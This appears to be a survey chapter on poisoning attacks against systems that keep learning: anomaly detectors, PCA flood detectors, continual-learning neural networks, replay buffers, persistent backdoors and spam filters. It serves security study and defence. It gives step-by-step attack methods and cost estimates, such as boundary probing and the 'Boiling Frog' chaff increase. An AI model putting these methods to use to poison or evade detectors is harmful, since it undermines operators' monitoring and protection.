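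## Anomaly detectors that relearn what is normal

An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm about anything too different. Unlike the filters in the last section, which the operator set on clean data and left unchanged, it can rarely stay fixed for long. Web traffic, for example, changes with the time of day and the software people use, so many detectors retrain on data they have recently accepted. An attacker can exploit this by sending an example just inside the boundary of what the detector accepts. Retraining on that example moves the boundary slightly towards the intended attack, so the next example can go a little further. After enough repetitions, the detector accepts an attack that it would have blocked at the start.

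### Moving the centre

The simplest detector of this kind keeps the average $c$ of the normal data as its centre and accepts a point $x$ if $\|x-c\|\le r$. Nelson and Joseph (2006) analysed a version that never removes old points from the average. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, extended the analysis to versions that remove them, and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) gives a longer treatment. In both of these papers, only accepted points update the centre, and the radius $r$ stays fixed. Operators usually set the radius by hand, and a detector that learned it would let attackers poison the radius as well as the centre.

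Suppose the detector starts with $n$ clean points and the attacker supplies everything that arrives afterwards. If all data counts equally, attack point $i$ changes the centre by

$$c_i - c_{i-1} = \frac{1}{n+i}\,(x_i - c_{i-1}).$$

The best choice is a point on the boundary, in the direction of the attack that the attacker wants to get accepted. The centre then moves by $r/(n+i)$. After $i$ such points it has moved by

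$$D = r\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; r\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad i \ge n\left(e^{D/r}-1\right).$$

The steps get shorter because each new point is averaged with all the earlier ones, including the attacker's own. If every new point instead has a fixed weight of $1/n$, each step has length $r/n$ and the attacker needs only $nD/r$ points to move the centre by $D$. After that shift, the detector accepts targets that originally lay up to $r+D$ from the centre.

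The table gives the approximate number of attack points for $n=1{,}000$.

| How the detector treats old data | Shift of $0.18r$ | Shift of $r$ | Shift of $3r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything equally | 200 | 1,700 | 19,000 |
| Fixed weight of 1/1,000 per new point | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Averages the latest 1,000 points | 170 | 700 | 1,700 |

Kloft and Laskov treat the last rule, which drops the oldest point, as similar to a fixed weight, but it is easier to attack than a fixed weight because each attack point replaces an old one that lies well behind the current centre. They also tried removing whichever stored point was most similar to the new one, hoping to preserve variety. In simulations with 100 starting points, the centre still moved at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more features. With 100 features, this rule was less secure than a fixed weight.

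A detector that weighs all past points equally is safer but slow to follow legitimate changes. If normal traffic shifts after a million points, the detector needs another million to move its estimate halfway to the new normal. A detector that gives each new point a fixed weight of 1/1,000 needs about 700. Forgetting old points helps the detector adapt but also makes it easier for an attacker to move, as a higher learning rate does for a classifier.

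### Retraining in batches

A detector that retrains once a week is harder to move than one that updates after every point. All the attack points sent in one week face the same boundary, so a single retraining moves the centre by less than $r$, however many points the attacker sends. For a detector that remembers everything, Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the number of attack points needed over $T$ retrainings as at least

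$$n\left[\left(1-\frac{D}{rT}\right)^{-T}-1\right].$$

With 1,000 initial points, an attacker cannot achieve a shift of $3r$ in three retrainings. The number of points the attacker needs falls from about 255,000 over four retrainings to 34,000 over ten and 21,000 over 52.

Clean starting data also limits how far the attacker can move the centre. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analysed the same detector without clean starting data, and there the attacker could move the centre by a whole radius at the first step with a single point.

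### When most of the traffic is honest

Attackers seldom supply all the traffic. If a share $\nu$ of arriving points is poisoned, the poison pushes the centre outwards by an average of $\nu r$, divided by the number of points in memory, at each step. Honest points pull it back by $(1-\nu)D$, divided by the same number. The two balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r.$$

On average, the centre stops moving at this distance. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can shift it by about $0.05r$, and one with 20% by $0.25r$. A shift of $3r$ requires 75% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved this limit for a detector with a fixed weight, but it also applies to a detector that keeps all its data, because the size of the memory cancels out. Forgetting old data affects only how soon the attacker reaches the limit. With $n=1{,}000$ and a 5% share, reaching nine-tenths of the limit takes about 2,400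 arrivals with a fixed weight and about 10,300 if the detector keeps all its data.

The limit applies to the centre's average position, so random variation can carry the centre past it. Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, the standard deviation is at most about $0.024r$ for the same 5% attacker and a fixed weight. A patient attacker might therefore succeed by luck if the target is only slightly beyond the limit.

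There is a more serious problem. The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points, but as the centre moves, some of them fall outside the boundary. They then no longer pull it back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false alarms. If the detector rejects more than a share $\alpha$ of honest points, it returns to a safe earlier state or stops learning. The average shift then cannot exceed

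$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}\,r.$$

With $\nu=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.005$, this is about $0.058r$, slightly more than the $0.053r$ allowed when no honest point is rejected. The proof also assumes that honest data is spread symmetrically along the attacker's direction. In practice, someone also has to work out which alarms were false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

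### Tests on web requests

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They used 2,950 normal requests and 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run the attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

Against the rule that removes the most similar point, an attacker with full control moved the boundary far enough to accept each exploit after replacing between 2% and 35% of the 250 training points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. Progress was about half as fast as the theory for a fixed weight predicts, partly because attackers can send only valid requests, not arbitrary points. Kloft and Laskov built their attack requests by joining pieces of normal ones. They suggest hiding these pieces in parts of a request that the server ignores, though very long requests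 could look suspicious.

The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At these distances, keeping every past data point gives almost no protection, as the first column of the table above shows. The difference between 19,000 and 3,000 points matters only for attacks that look very different from normal traffic.

An attacker with partial control would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations agreed closely with these figures. For the most distant exploit, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Sending one request in ten would take many requests and be conspicuous on a busy public site, but it might take only a few requests an hour on a little-used internal server.

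### What the attacker has to find out

The attacker needs to know the centre and the radius to place every point exactly on the boundary. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows both, but argue that an attacker who can observe traffic to the same application can estimate the centre from it, since the detector trains on much the same data.

An attacker can often find the boundary by probing. Barreno and colleagues point out that the attacker can learn where the boundary lies from replies such as "Request denied", and that a few well-chosen probes may be enough if the attacker knows which algorithm the detector uses. Along a line between an accepted point and a rejected one, each probe halves the uncertainty, so ten reduce it to a thousandth. To find the whole sphere with 250 features, the attacker would need 251 boundary points and therefore about 2,500 probes, many of which would raise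 alarms. Accepted probes would also move the centre slightly.

A cautious attacker can stay well inside the estimated boundary instead. Placing every point at $0.8r$ raises the number of points needed for a $3r$ shift from 3,000 to 3,750 if each new point has a fixed weight. If the detector keeps all past data, the number more than doubles, from about 19,000 to 41,500. Uncertainty about the radius therefore adds many more points to the attack when the detector has a long memory.

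The update rule is harder to discover from a few replies, but an attacker can measure its effect. If 100 boundary points move the boundary by a tenth of a radius, each has a weight of about 1/1,000. The attacker can repeat the measurement later to see whether that weight is shrinking. This requires no extra points, since the test points are also part of the attack.

### Poisoning a detector of network floods

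Some detectors learn which combinations of measurements normally vary together, as well as the average. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, attacked one that looks for denial-of-service floods, in which an attacker sends so much traffic that the victim's service fails. The detector watches the links of a backbone network, the high-capacity network that connects smaller ones. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the measurements vary most. If $x$ is the vector of traffic on all the links, $\hat c$ its average and $P$ the operation that removes those few normal directions, the detector raises an alarm when

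$$\|P(x-\hat c)\|^2 > q$$

for some threshold $q$. The attacker's plan is to make the flood's route one of the normal directions. During training, the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, in irregular amounts along that route. PCA then treats large swings on the route as ordinary, and $P$ removes most of the flood before the comparison with $q$.

Nelson reports the experiments in detail. They used data from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes, and trained the detector on one week of traffic before testing it on floods in the next. Nelson compared three attackers:

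- An uninformed attacker adds chaff at random times.
- A locally informed one sees the traffic on the link where the chaff enters the network and adds more when that traffic is already high.
- A globally informed one knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere.

Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When chaff raised average link traffic by 10%, it missed 28% against the locally informed attacker and 38% against the globally informed one. Random chaff had the smallest effect. Most of the advantage therefore came from watching a single link, which is possible from one compromised router. At 20% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the detector performed close to chance.

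The defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. A few extreme values can't inflate this measure of spread. For the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If 40 replaces 12, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE searches for directions with a large spread by this measure and sets its alarm threshold from medians.

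This roughly halved the share of floods that got through at each level of chaff. ANTIDOTE did slightly worse than PCA with no poison, but was already better at 5% chaff. The globally informed attack, the strongest against PCA, was now the weakest. This result may overstate ANTIDOTE's robustness, because Nelson designed the attack against PCA and did not design a new one against ANTIDOTE. Random chaff remained as effective as before, because it shifted about half of the readings by the same amount, and it is hard to identify the normal half from a median.

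Nelson also describes a gradual version, called the "Boiling Frog" attack, against a detector that retrains every week after discarding any data that set off an alarm. The attacker starts with a little chaff and increases it by a fixed percentage each week, so the detector trained on last week's chaff accepts most of this week's. Growth of 5% or 15% a week greatly increased the share of missed floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks but was less noticeable. Chaff growing at 1% a week takes about 70 weeks to double, compared with five weeks at 15%.

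### Industrial control systems

Factories and water networks also use anomaly detectors, which check whether readings from many sensors are consistent with each other over time. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) studies attacks on these detectors. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* claims to be the first study of poisoning neural-network detectors that train online on several related series of measurements. It examines, among other things, whether the poison transfers to other detectors and whether it works while the plant is actively countering it.

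The moving-centre model leaves out much of what happens in a plant. The limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$ depends on honest points pulling the centre back, but an attacker who has taken over a sensor supplies all of its readings, so for that sensor alone $\nu$ is 1 and there is no limit. The protection has to come from other sensors, whose readings can contradict the false ones. For example, a false reading might show a water tank filling up while the flow meters show nothing going in. The plant may also react to the false reading, for instance by opening a valve, and so change the data that the attacker was planning to poison next.

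### Slow poisoning and honest change

Kloft and Laskov's limit assumes that the average of the honest data never moves, but detectors keep learning because it does. If honest traffic drifts by $0.05r$ for every $n$ points, a centre that gives each new point a fixed weight of $1/n$ trails about $0.05r$ behind. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can open nearly the same gap when there is no drift. Either can trigger a limit on false alarms. Switching off learning is the right response to poison, but after a genuine change in honest traffic it leaves the detector permanently out of date.

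A better statistical test on the same data would not always distinguish an attack from a legitimate change. If a new phone app starts to produce 5% of a site's requests, and these lie near the detector's boundary, the detector should learn to treat them as normal. But an attacker could send exactly the same requests, and no calculation on the stream alone could tell the two cases apart. Hu and Duan's 2026 proof about continual learning, described in the last section, rests on a similar ambiguity. Barreno and colleagues had already listed drift as a possible sign of an attack on an online learner, but left open when it would reveal one.

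Operators therefore need information from outside the stream. They could check who is sending the unusual requests, or ask whether the company has recently released an app. Comparing the current model with one from six months ago, instead of last week's, would make gradual changes easier to see, but it would not show whether the cause was malicious. Chaff that grows by 5% a week, for example, is about 3.6 times as large after 26 weeks.

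Barreno and colleagues suggest a more direct check: testing the detector after each retraining on a stored set of known intrusions and their variants. If it begins to accept many of these, it has probably shifted in a dangerous direction, whatever the cause. The test could miss an attacker who is shifting the detector to accept a new kind of intrusion, and catching new intrusions is the main reason for using an anomaly detector.

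## Neural networks that keep training

No short formula can predict how far a neural network will move, as one could for the last section's detectors, because the effect of changing one parameter depends on the values of many others. The chain of derivatives from the second section still applies, but calculating it over thousands of updates to a large network takes more computing power than most attackers have, so they usually plan only one update ahead.

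Suppose a network with parameters $\theta$ takes a step of size $\beta$ on a batch of examples $S$. Its loss on some other set of examples $V$ becomes approximately

$$L_V(\theta)-\beta\,g_V^\top g_S,$$

where $g_V$ and $g_S$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. Usually these gradients point in similar directions, so training on $S$ also improves the model on $V$. If the product $g_V^\top g_S$ is negative, training on $S$ makes the model worse on $V$. An attacker can try to make it negative by changing the new data or by changing the model that receives it.

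### Preparing a network to fail

Two networks can make identical predictions and still change very differently when trained on the same example. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, $u$ and $v$. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same predictions as weights of 10 and 0.1, so no accuracy test can distinguish the two versions. Both are then trained on one ordinary example with input 1 and label 1.1, using the squared loss $\frac12(uv-1.1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The first network's output rises from 1 to about 1.02, while the second's rises to about 2. A linear model can't have a hidden weakness of this kind, because its weights can be calculated from its predictions on enough different inputs.

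Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, turned this kind of hidden sensitivity into an attack. In a preparatory phase, the attacker changes the model gradually while keeping its accuracy nearly normal. One final "trigger" batch then does the damage in a single update, before anyone monitoring accuracy can react. The attacker looks for a prepared model $\theta$ that solves

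$$\min_{\theta}\; g_V(\theta)^\top g_S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_V(\theta)\le L_V(\theta_{\text{clean}})+\gamma,$$

where $S$ is the trigger batch, $V$ is a validation set, $\theta_{\text{clean}}$ is the model without the preparation and $\gamma$ is the loss of performance that the attacker thinks will go unnoticed.

The attacker can't set $\theta$ directly, so they slightly alter the images in each preparatory batch until its gradient lines up with

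$$g_{\text{clean}}+\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\big(g_V^\top g_S\big).$$

The first term is the gradient of the unaltered batch, which keeps the model learning normally. The second term makes each update reduce the product $g_V^\top g_S$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

This attacker knows the model's parameters at every step, sees each batch before the learner does, and has validation data. They also need to know the trigger batch in advance, which is easy if they supply it. They don't need to see the other future batches, because each calculation uses the current model in place of the model that will receive the trigger batch.

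Pang and colleagues tested the attack on a network already trained for 40 epochs on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the tests with a poisoned trigger, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range.

| Attack | Accuracy before the trigger | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Poisoned trigger only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Preparation, then a clean trigger | 80.9% | 76.9% |
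| Preparation, with the trigger optimised alongside it | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| The same, with the learner's momentum raised | 81.3% | 69.4% |

Preparation therefore made the last batch about four times as harmful, though it also lowered accuracy by two or three points beforehand. The last row isn't purely data poisoning because it involves changing momentum, a setting of the learner that carries part of each update over into the next. An attacker who only supplies images cannot change that setting. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch, accuracy fell by about 6 points at the trigger instead of 12.

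The paper's most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% in one update, comes from a simulation of federated learning. The attacker altered the gradients that participants send to the server, which gives much more direct control than altering images. After 1,000 preparatory updates, an ordinary clean batch was enough to cause the collapse. 200 preparatory updates followed by a poisoned batch did more damage than 500 followed by a clean one.

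### Clipping gradients and comparing old models

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit, so no single batch can move the model far. Pang and colleagues compared the prepared attack with a direct one, which sends harmful gradients only in the last update. The table shows accuracy after that update in the federated simulation.

| Attack | No clipping | Limit of 10 | Limit of 1 | Limit of 0.1 |
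|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10% | 72% | 83% | 84% |
| Preparation, then a clean batch ($\lambda=0.02$) | 22% | 28% | 70% | 81% |

Clipping stops the direct attack at a much looser threshold because that attack needs very large gradients, whereas a prepared model can fail after a step of ordinary length. In the two-weight example, if the second network's gradient were clipped to the length of the first's, the step would still move the second network's output by 0.14, seven times as far as the first network's output moves. Strict clipping works against both attacks, but it also slows learning from clean data.

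It also matters whether the server clips before or after adding the gradients. In this simulation, it added 100 gradients and clipped the total, so an attacker could control the result by changing just one of them. If the server instead clips each gradient to length $\eta$ before adding them, an attacker who controls $M$ participants can contribute at most $M\eta$ in total.

The evidence on anomaly detection is weaker. Four methods scored images by how typical their internal features were, and the preparatory images looked less unusual than those from a direct attack. But Pang and colleagues compare only the scores and don't show how many poisoned images a detector would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

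*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the current model's output on each example with that of an older copy. The attacker designs the poison for the current model, so the two outputs tend to differ more on poisoned images than on clean ones. For a ResNet and its version from 20 epochs earlier, the average difference was 1.58 on poisoned images and 0.47 on clean ones. The signal is less reliable on other networks. For VGG-11, poisoned images scored no higher than clean ones at 20 epochs, and the gap became clear only at 28.

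Their defence alters suspicious images to lower the loss until the disagreement is small enough. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a model that started at 86.3% accuracy.

| Defence | After a clean stream | After preparation | After the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correcting suspicious images | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

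The undefended model collapsed further than in Pang and colleagues' tests with altered images, but this attack was easy to detect. Accuracy had already fallen by more than ten points, and training loss passed the monitor's threshold after a single preparatory batch. Clipping, a far simpler defense, gave most of the protection and did better on clean data.

Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the comparison and tries to evade it by designing poison that the old model treats normally. On an undefended network, this restriction weakened the attack, reducing the drop at the trigger from 30 points to between 21 and 5, depending on how strict the restriction was.

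### Forgetting

A network that trains on new material often loses skills it learned earlier, even if nobody attacks it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In the formula above, $V$ is the old task, $S$ is the new one, and the product of their gradients is negative.

Continual learning methods try to prevent this. Regularisation-based methods penalise changes to parameters that earlier tasks relied on. In the version that Hu and Duan analyse, the learner moves from its previous model $w_{t-1}$ to the model $w$ with the lowest value of

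$$L_t(w)+\frac12(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1}),$$

where $L_t(w)$ is the average loss on the data for task $t$ and the matrix $H_t$ determines how much it costs to change each parameter. Replay methods keep a small buffer of old examples and mix some of them into each new batch. Other methods give each task parameters of its own.

Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, designed poison that makes regularisation-based learners forget. The attacker has the current model and the data for the next task, but not the data from earlier tasks or the method that the victim uses against forgetting. The attack has two steps:

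1. The attacker reconstructs rough substitutes for the old data. They search for images that the model assigns to each old class, favouring smooth images whose internal statistics match those stored in the network.
2. They add a small amount of noise to each new training image, chosen so that a model trained on these images does badly on the reconstructed ones.

Ideally, the second step would follow the victim's whole training run. Abbasi and colleagues instead simulate a single update, which amounts to making the product of the old and new gradients as negative as the noise limit allows. The simulated update leaves out the victim's penalty on changing old parameters because the attacker doesn't know that penalty. The noise still reduced the performance of several regularisation-based methods.

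A "reckless" attacker ignores how well the victim learns the new task. A "cautious" one subtracts a multiple of the loss on clean new data from the objective it maximizes, so the model still performs well on the new task while forgetting the others. An operator who tests only the latest task could miss the attack. Testing the model on a small, trusted set of examples from every old task would reveal the forgetting, though not its cause.

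BrainWash requires less knowledge than most white-box attacks, but the attacker must still have the model's exact parameters and alter every image in the new task. These conditions are more likely to hold for a company that fine-tunes a public model on data from one supplier than for a service that collects a few images from each of many users.

### Blocking what comes next

An attacker can also try to stop a model from learning something later. Kluss and Bunzel require the attacker to know the data of at least one task and one label from another task. Two of their six attacks need little more than this. The label exchange described earlier gives current images the label of a later class. The full-tensor exchange keeps the current label but replaces the images with those of the later class, so the attacker also needs images of that class.

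Label exchange lowered accuracy on the later class by up to 62 percentage points on handwritten digits, and lowered accuracy by up to 40 points on CIFAR-10 for DER, a method that adds new network components for each task. Replacing the images caused its largest drop on the digits, 60 points, when the poisoned class came first and the targeted class came last. On CIFAR-10, it did less to block new learning but increased forgetting by up to about 25 points.

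Two of the four subtler, gradient-based attacks poison the targeted class's own training images, and they reduced accuracy on that class to near zero in most cases. The other two are closer to the paper's main idea because they poison one class to block learning of a later class whose data stays clean. Their results were weak and inconsistent, and one of these attacks improved accuracy on the later class in five of eight cases with iCaRL, a replay method.

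The results show that crude poison can block later learning, but give little evidence that subtle poison can. The crude attacks replaced the labels or images of a whole class. An operator who knows which classes the model is due to learn could easily notice a label that arrives too early. Kluss and Bunzel leave other task orders and attacks on small parts of a class for future work.

### Replay buffers as a target

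Replay weakens some poisoning attacks because retraining on clean old examples counteracts the poison. When Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, the replay method iCaRL did better than elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a regularisation-based method, but iCaRL did much worse when poisoning was frequent. They attribute this to its lack of a regulariser, which leaves it more sensitive to noise aimed at the most important features.

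Storing examples can also prolong an attack. In a simple stream, a poisoned example directly affects one update. If it enters a buffer of 1,000 examples and the learner replays 100 of them at random in each update, the model trains on it about once every ten updates, or about 50 times over 500 updates if it stays in the buffer.

*Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) describes an attacker who leaves every example unchanged and controls only which ones the learner replays. The attacker could be an insider or someone who has broken into the service that selects stored examples. Like the attacks on data order in the second section, this one works through selection alone, but the attacker must also pass an audit, in which the operator checks that the learner replays the usual number of examples and that the mix of classes stays close to a normal mix $p_0$.

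The attacker gives each class $c$ a score $u_c$ for how much harm extra replay of that class would do, and then solves

$$\max_p\;\sum_c u_c\,p_c\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Div}(p,p_0)\le\delta,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of replay that goes to class $c$ and $\mathrm{Div}$ is the measure of difference that the audit uses. More replay for some classes means less for others, which the model then forgets.

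The choice of measure affects what the attacker can do. One option is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. If ten classes have equal shares and the audit allows a total variation of 0.1, the attacker can remove one class from replay and double the share of another. Under the other measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best attack multiplies each normal share by an exponential function of its score and rescales the results. All the shares then change more smoothly, and no class disappears.

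Sharshar and colleagues report that the attack lowered final accuracy and increased forgetting on four image benchmarks against four replay methods. The total-variation version did more harm but was easier to detect, especially when the audit also set tight limits for each class. The smoother version mostly went undetected.

This attacker needs little information about the network. They use the labels in the buffer, the audit rule and a rough score for each class's effect, such as a running average of its loss. The scores can be out of date, but the attack has no effect if they are the same for every class.

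Random variation limits how strict an audit of a single batch can be. If a learner draws 100 examples at random from ten equally common classes, the count for each class has a standard deviation of 3, so a drop from 10 to 8 in one batch could easily be chance. Averaged over 100 batches, the count has a standard deviation of only 0.3, and the same drop is obvious. Sharshar and colleagues' attacker can also plan around an audit over several batches, so the amount of deviation the operator tolerates still determines how much harm is possible. A learner without a replay buffer is not exposed to this attack.

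### Do backdoors survive later training?

A network that keeps training on clean data may forget a backdoor that an attacker has planted. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in a ResNet-18 during its first task, then trained it on further image classes. All three stopped working after two or three new tasks, even though the network used a method to reduce forgetting.

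Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of the network that later training changes little. In one test, they picked 200 neurons that were important for the first task and 200 at random. After four more tasks, the weights of the important neurons had changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4%. A backdoor that uses the stable neurons should therefore last longer.

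Regularisation-based methods also changed parameters less than replay methods. In a small network, the average change was 3.93 for EWC, which uses regularisation, and 9.52 for A-GEM, which uses replay. This suggests that a learner designed to retain what it has already learned may also retain a backdoor, if the attacker places it in parameters that change little.

Guo and colleagues' two persistent attacks require the attacker to do more than send data. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the loss, for example in an open-source library, and the altered code creates poisoned examples during training. In the latent task backdoor, the attacker controls the training of a single task, and the others are clean. Guo and colleagues report consistently high success against six continual learning methods, and both attacks evaded two existing defences.

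The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary poisoned data can leave a lasting backdoor, and these results don't show that it can. Abbasi and colleagues cite earlier work by Umer and colleagues in which a backdoor remained effective as the model learned new tasks. In Souly and colleagues' language-model experiments, described earlier, some backdoors nearly vanished and others faded slowly. The demonstration that three standard backdoors disappear used only one network, one dataset and one learning method.

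Persistence also matters less to an attacker who can keep sending data than to one who has only one chance. If each new task removes half of a backdoor's effect, the first attacker can restore the effect by poisoning later tasks.

### When continual learning can still converge

Hu and Duan classify attacks on continual learning by three properties. An attack is frequent if it affects a fixed share of the $T$ tasks, and infrequent if it affects a fixed number $K$ however long training continues. It is bounded if the allowed squared size of each attack, $M$, grows more slowly than $T$. It is shifted if the poison changes the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if its average effect is zero.

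| Frequency | Size | Shift | Can learning still converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee is possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee is possible |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Yes, with a suitable regulariser |

To see why, suppose each task gives one measurement of the same quantity, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner averages all $T$ measurements.

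- If the attacker adds $s$ to a share $\rho$ of the measurements, the average is wrong by $\rho s$ forever. More tasks don't help.
- If the attacker adds noise with an average of zero and variance $M$ to every measurement, the variance of the average is $(\sigma^2+M)/T$. This shrinks to zero only if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$.
- If the attacker adds $s$ to only $K$ measurements, the error is $Ks/T$. This shrinks to zero if $s$ is fixed, but an unlimited attacker can make $s$ as large as necessary.

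In the last case, the defender has to detect large attacks. Task-to-task verification, described in the section on filters, compares the last two updates and discards both if they disagree too much. The alarm threshold in Hu and Duan's theorem grows like $\sqrt T$, because the method must avoid false alarms over the whole run without assuming much about the noise. An attacker who stays below it can therefore add about $c\sqrt T$ to each of $K$ measurements, for some constant $c$. The squared error of the average is then

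$$\left(\frac{K\,c\sqrt T}{T}\right)^2=\frac{K^2c^2}{T},$$

which matches the $K^2/T$ rate that Hu and Duan proved.

Rejecting every suspicious task could leave the learner with nothing to learn from when attacks are frequent and non-shifted. Hu and Duan instead choose $H_t$ to limit the worst damage an attack can do. With the standard regulariser, an attacker can concentrate the poison on a combination of features about which the data contains little information, where a small change in the labels has a large effect on the model. The adjusted regulariser limits how much of the damage can come through any single combination.

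The assumptions behind these guarantees are strong. The model is linear, every task has the same true parameters, the attacker changes only the labels, and the tasks contain enough information about every feature. The proof that the adjusted regulariser speeds up convergence covers only a special case in which the tasks share the same basic structure and the most vulnerable directions stay fixed. An attacker who can poison a fixed share of the tasks also has little reason to keep the average effect at zero, since a consistent shift defeats the guarantee.

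The successful detection tests described earlier included a small neural network, which the theory doesn't cover. But the exact method is impractical for large networks because it requires storing about $3p^2$ extra numbers for $p$ parameters, or three trillion for a network with a million parameters. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation that reduces this to an amount proportional to $p$.

### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

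Some networks adjust themselves while in use without receiving any labels, which researchers call test-time adaptation. For example, a camera system trained on clear days could adapt to the foggy images it receives in winter. One common method recalculates how the network scales its internal features. If $x$ is a feature's value for one input, the network uses

$$z=\frac{x-m}{s},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch. The prediction for one person's input then depends partly on what other people have submitted.

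Suppose the network gives one answer when $z$ is positive and another when it is negative. In a batch of ten inputs, the victim's input is 0.5, eight other honest inputs average zero, and the attacker supplies the tenth. If the attacker submits 8, the batch average becomes 0.85. The victim's $z$ is now negative and the answer changes, even though the victim's input and the network's stored weights are the same as before.

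This attack is much harder without inside knowledge. To choose a suitable value, the attacker needs to know how the network turns inputs into features, what the victim will submit and which other inputs will share the batch. If the eight other values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can't see them, the same attack fails about 11% of the time. In a batch of 200 whose other inputs still average zero, a value of 8 raises the batch average to only about 0.04, so a single attacker would need a value of about 100. The attacker's input also has to be in the same batch as the victim's, which may be impossible if the service processes each customer's inputs separately.

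The operator can weaken the attack further by blending the batch average with an older one. If the new batch has a weight of 10% and the old average is zero, the attacker in the ten-input example moves the average to 0.085 instead of 0.85, and the victim gets the right answer. Blending also makes the system adapt more slowly to real changes such as fog.

Some systems also update their weights by training on their own most likely answers. A wrong answer that the attacker causes can then become a training label, so the harm may continue after the attacker's input is gone. Regularly resetting the system to its original weights would limit how long the harm lasts, but would also discard anything useful the system had learned.

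## Deployed systems that learn from their users

Outsiders seldom know exactly what a commercial system trains on or how often its model changes, so the evidence about real attacks is less precise than the evidence from the experiments described so far. Spam filters are among the better documented systems. Researchers have tested an open-source filter, and people at two companies have described attacks on their companies' filters.

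### Getting legitimate mail blocked

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how to attack SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In the scenario, an organisation trains SpamBayes on all its users' mail and retrains it periodically, for instance weekly. The attacker aims to make the filter block legitimate mail, and can write the body of an email but not its headers. Every attack email enters the training data labelled "spam".

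SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). If a share $s_w$ of the spam in the training data contains word $w$, and a share $h_w$ of the legitimate mail does, the basic score is

$$\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}.$$

The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole email. It classifies the email as legitimate, spam or unsure.

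A few attack emails are enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the training data has 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails, and a word occurs in 100 of the legitimate ones and 5 of the spam ones. Its basic score is 0.05, which is strong evidence that an email is legitimate. After the filter trains on 101 attack emails that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the score is 0.51, and SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. A rarer word, which occurs in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.91 and counts heavily against any email that contains it.

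Nelson and colleagues compared two attackers. The first knows only which language the victim's mail is in and fills each attack email with a long word list. The second wants to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and can guess some of its words.

| | Word-list attack | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The language of the mail | 30% of the words in the target message |
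| Clean training emails | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Attack emails | 101 (1%) | 300 (about 6%) |
| Effect | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified | 60% of target messages changed category |

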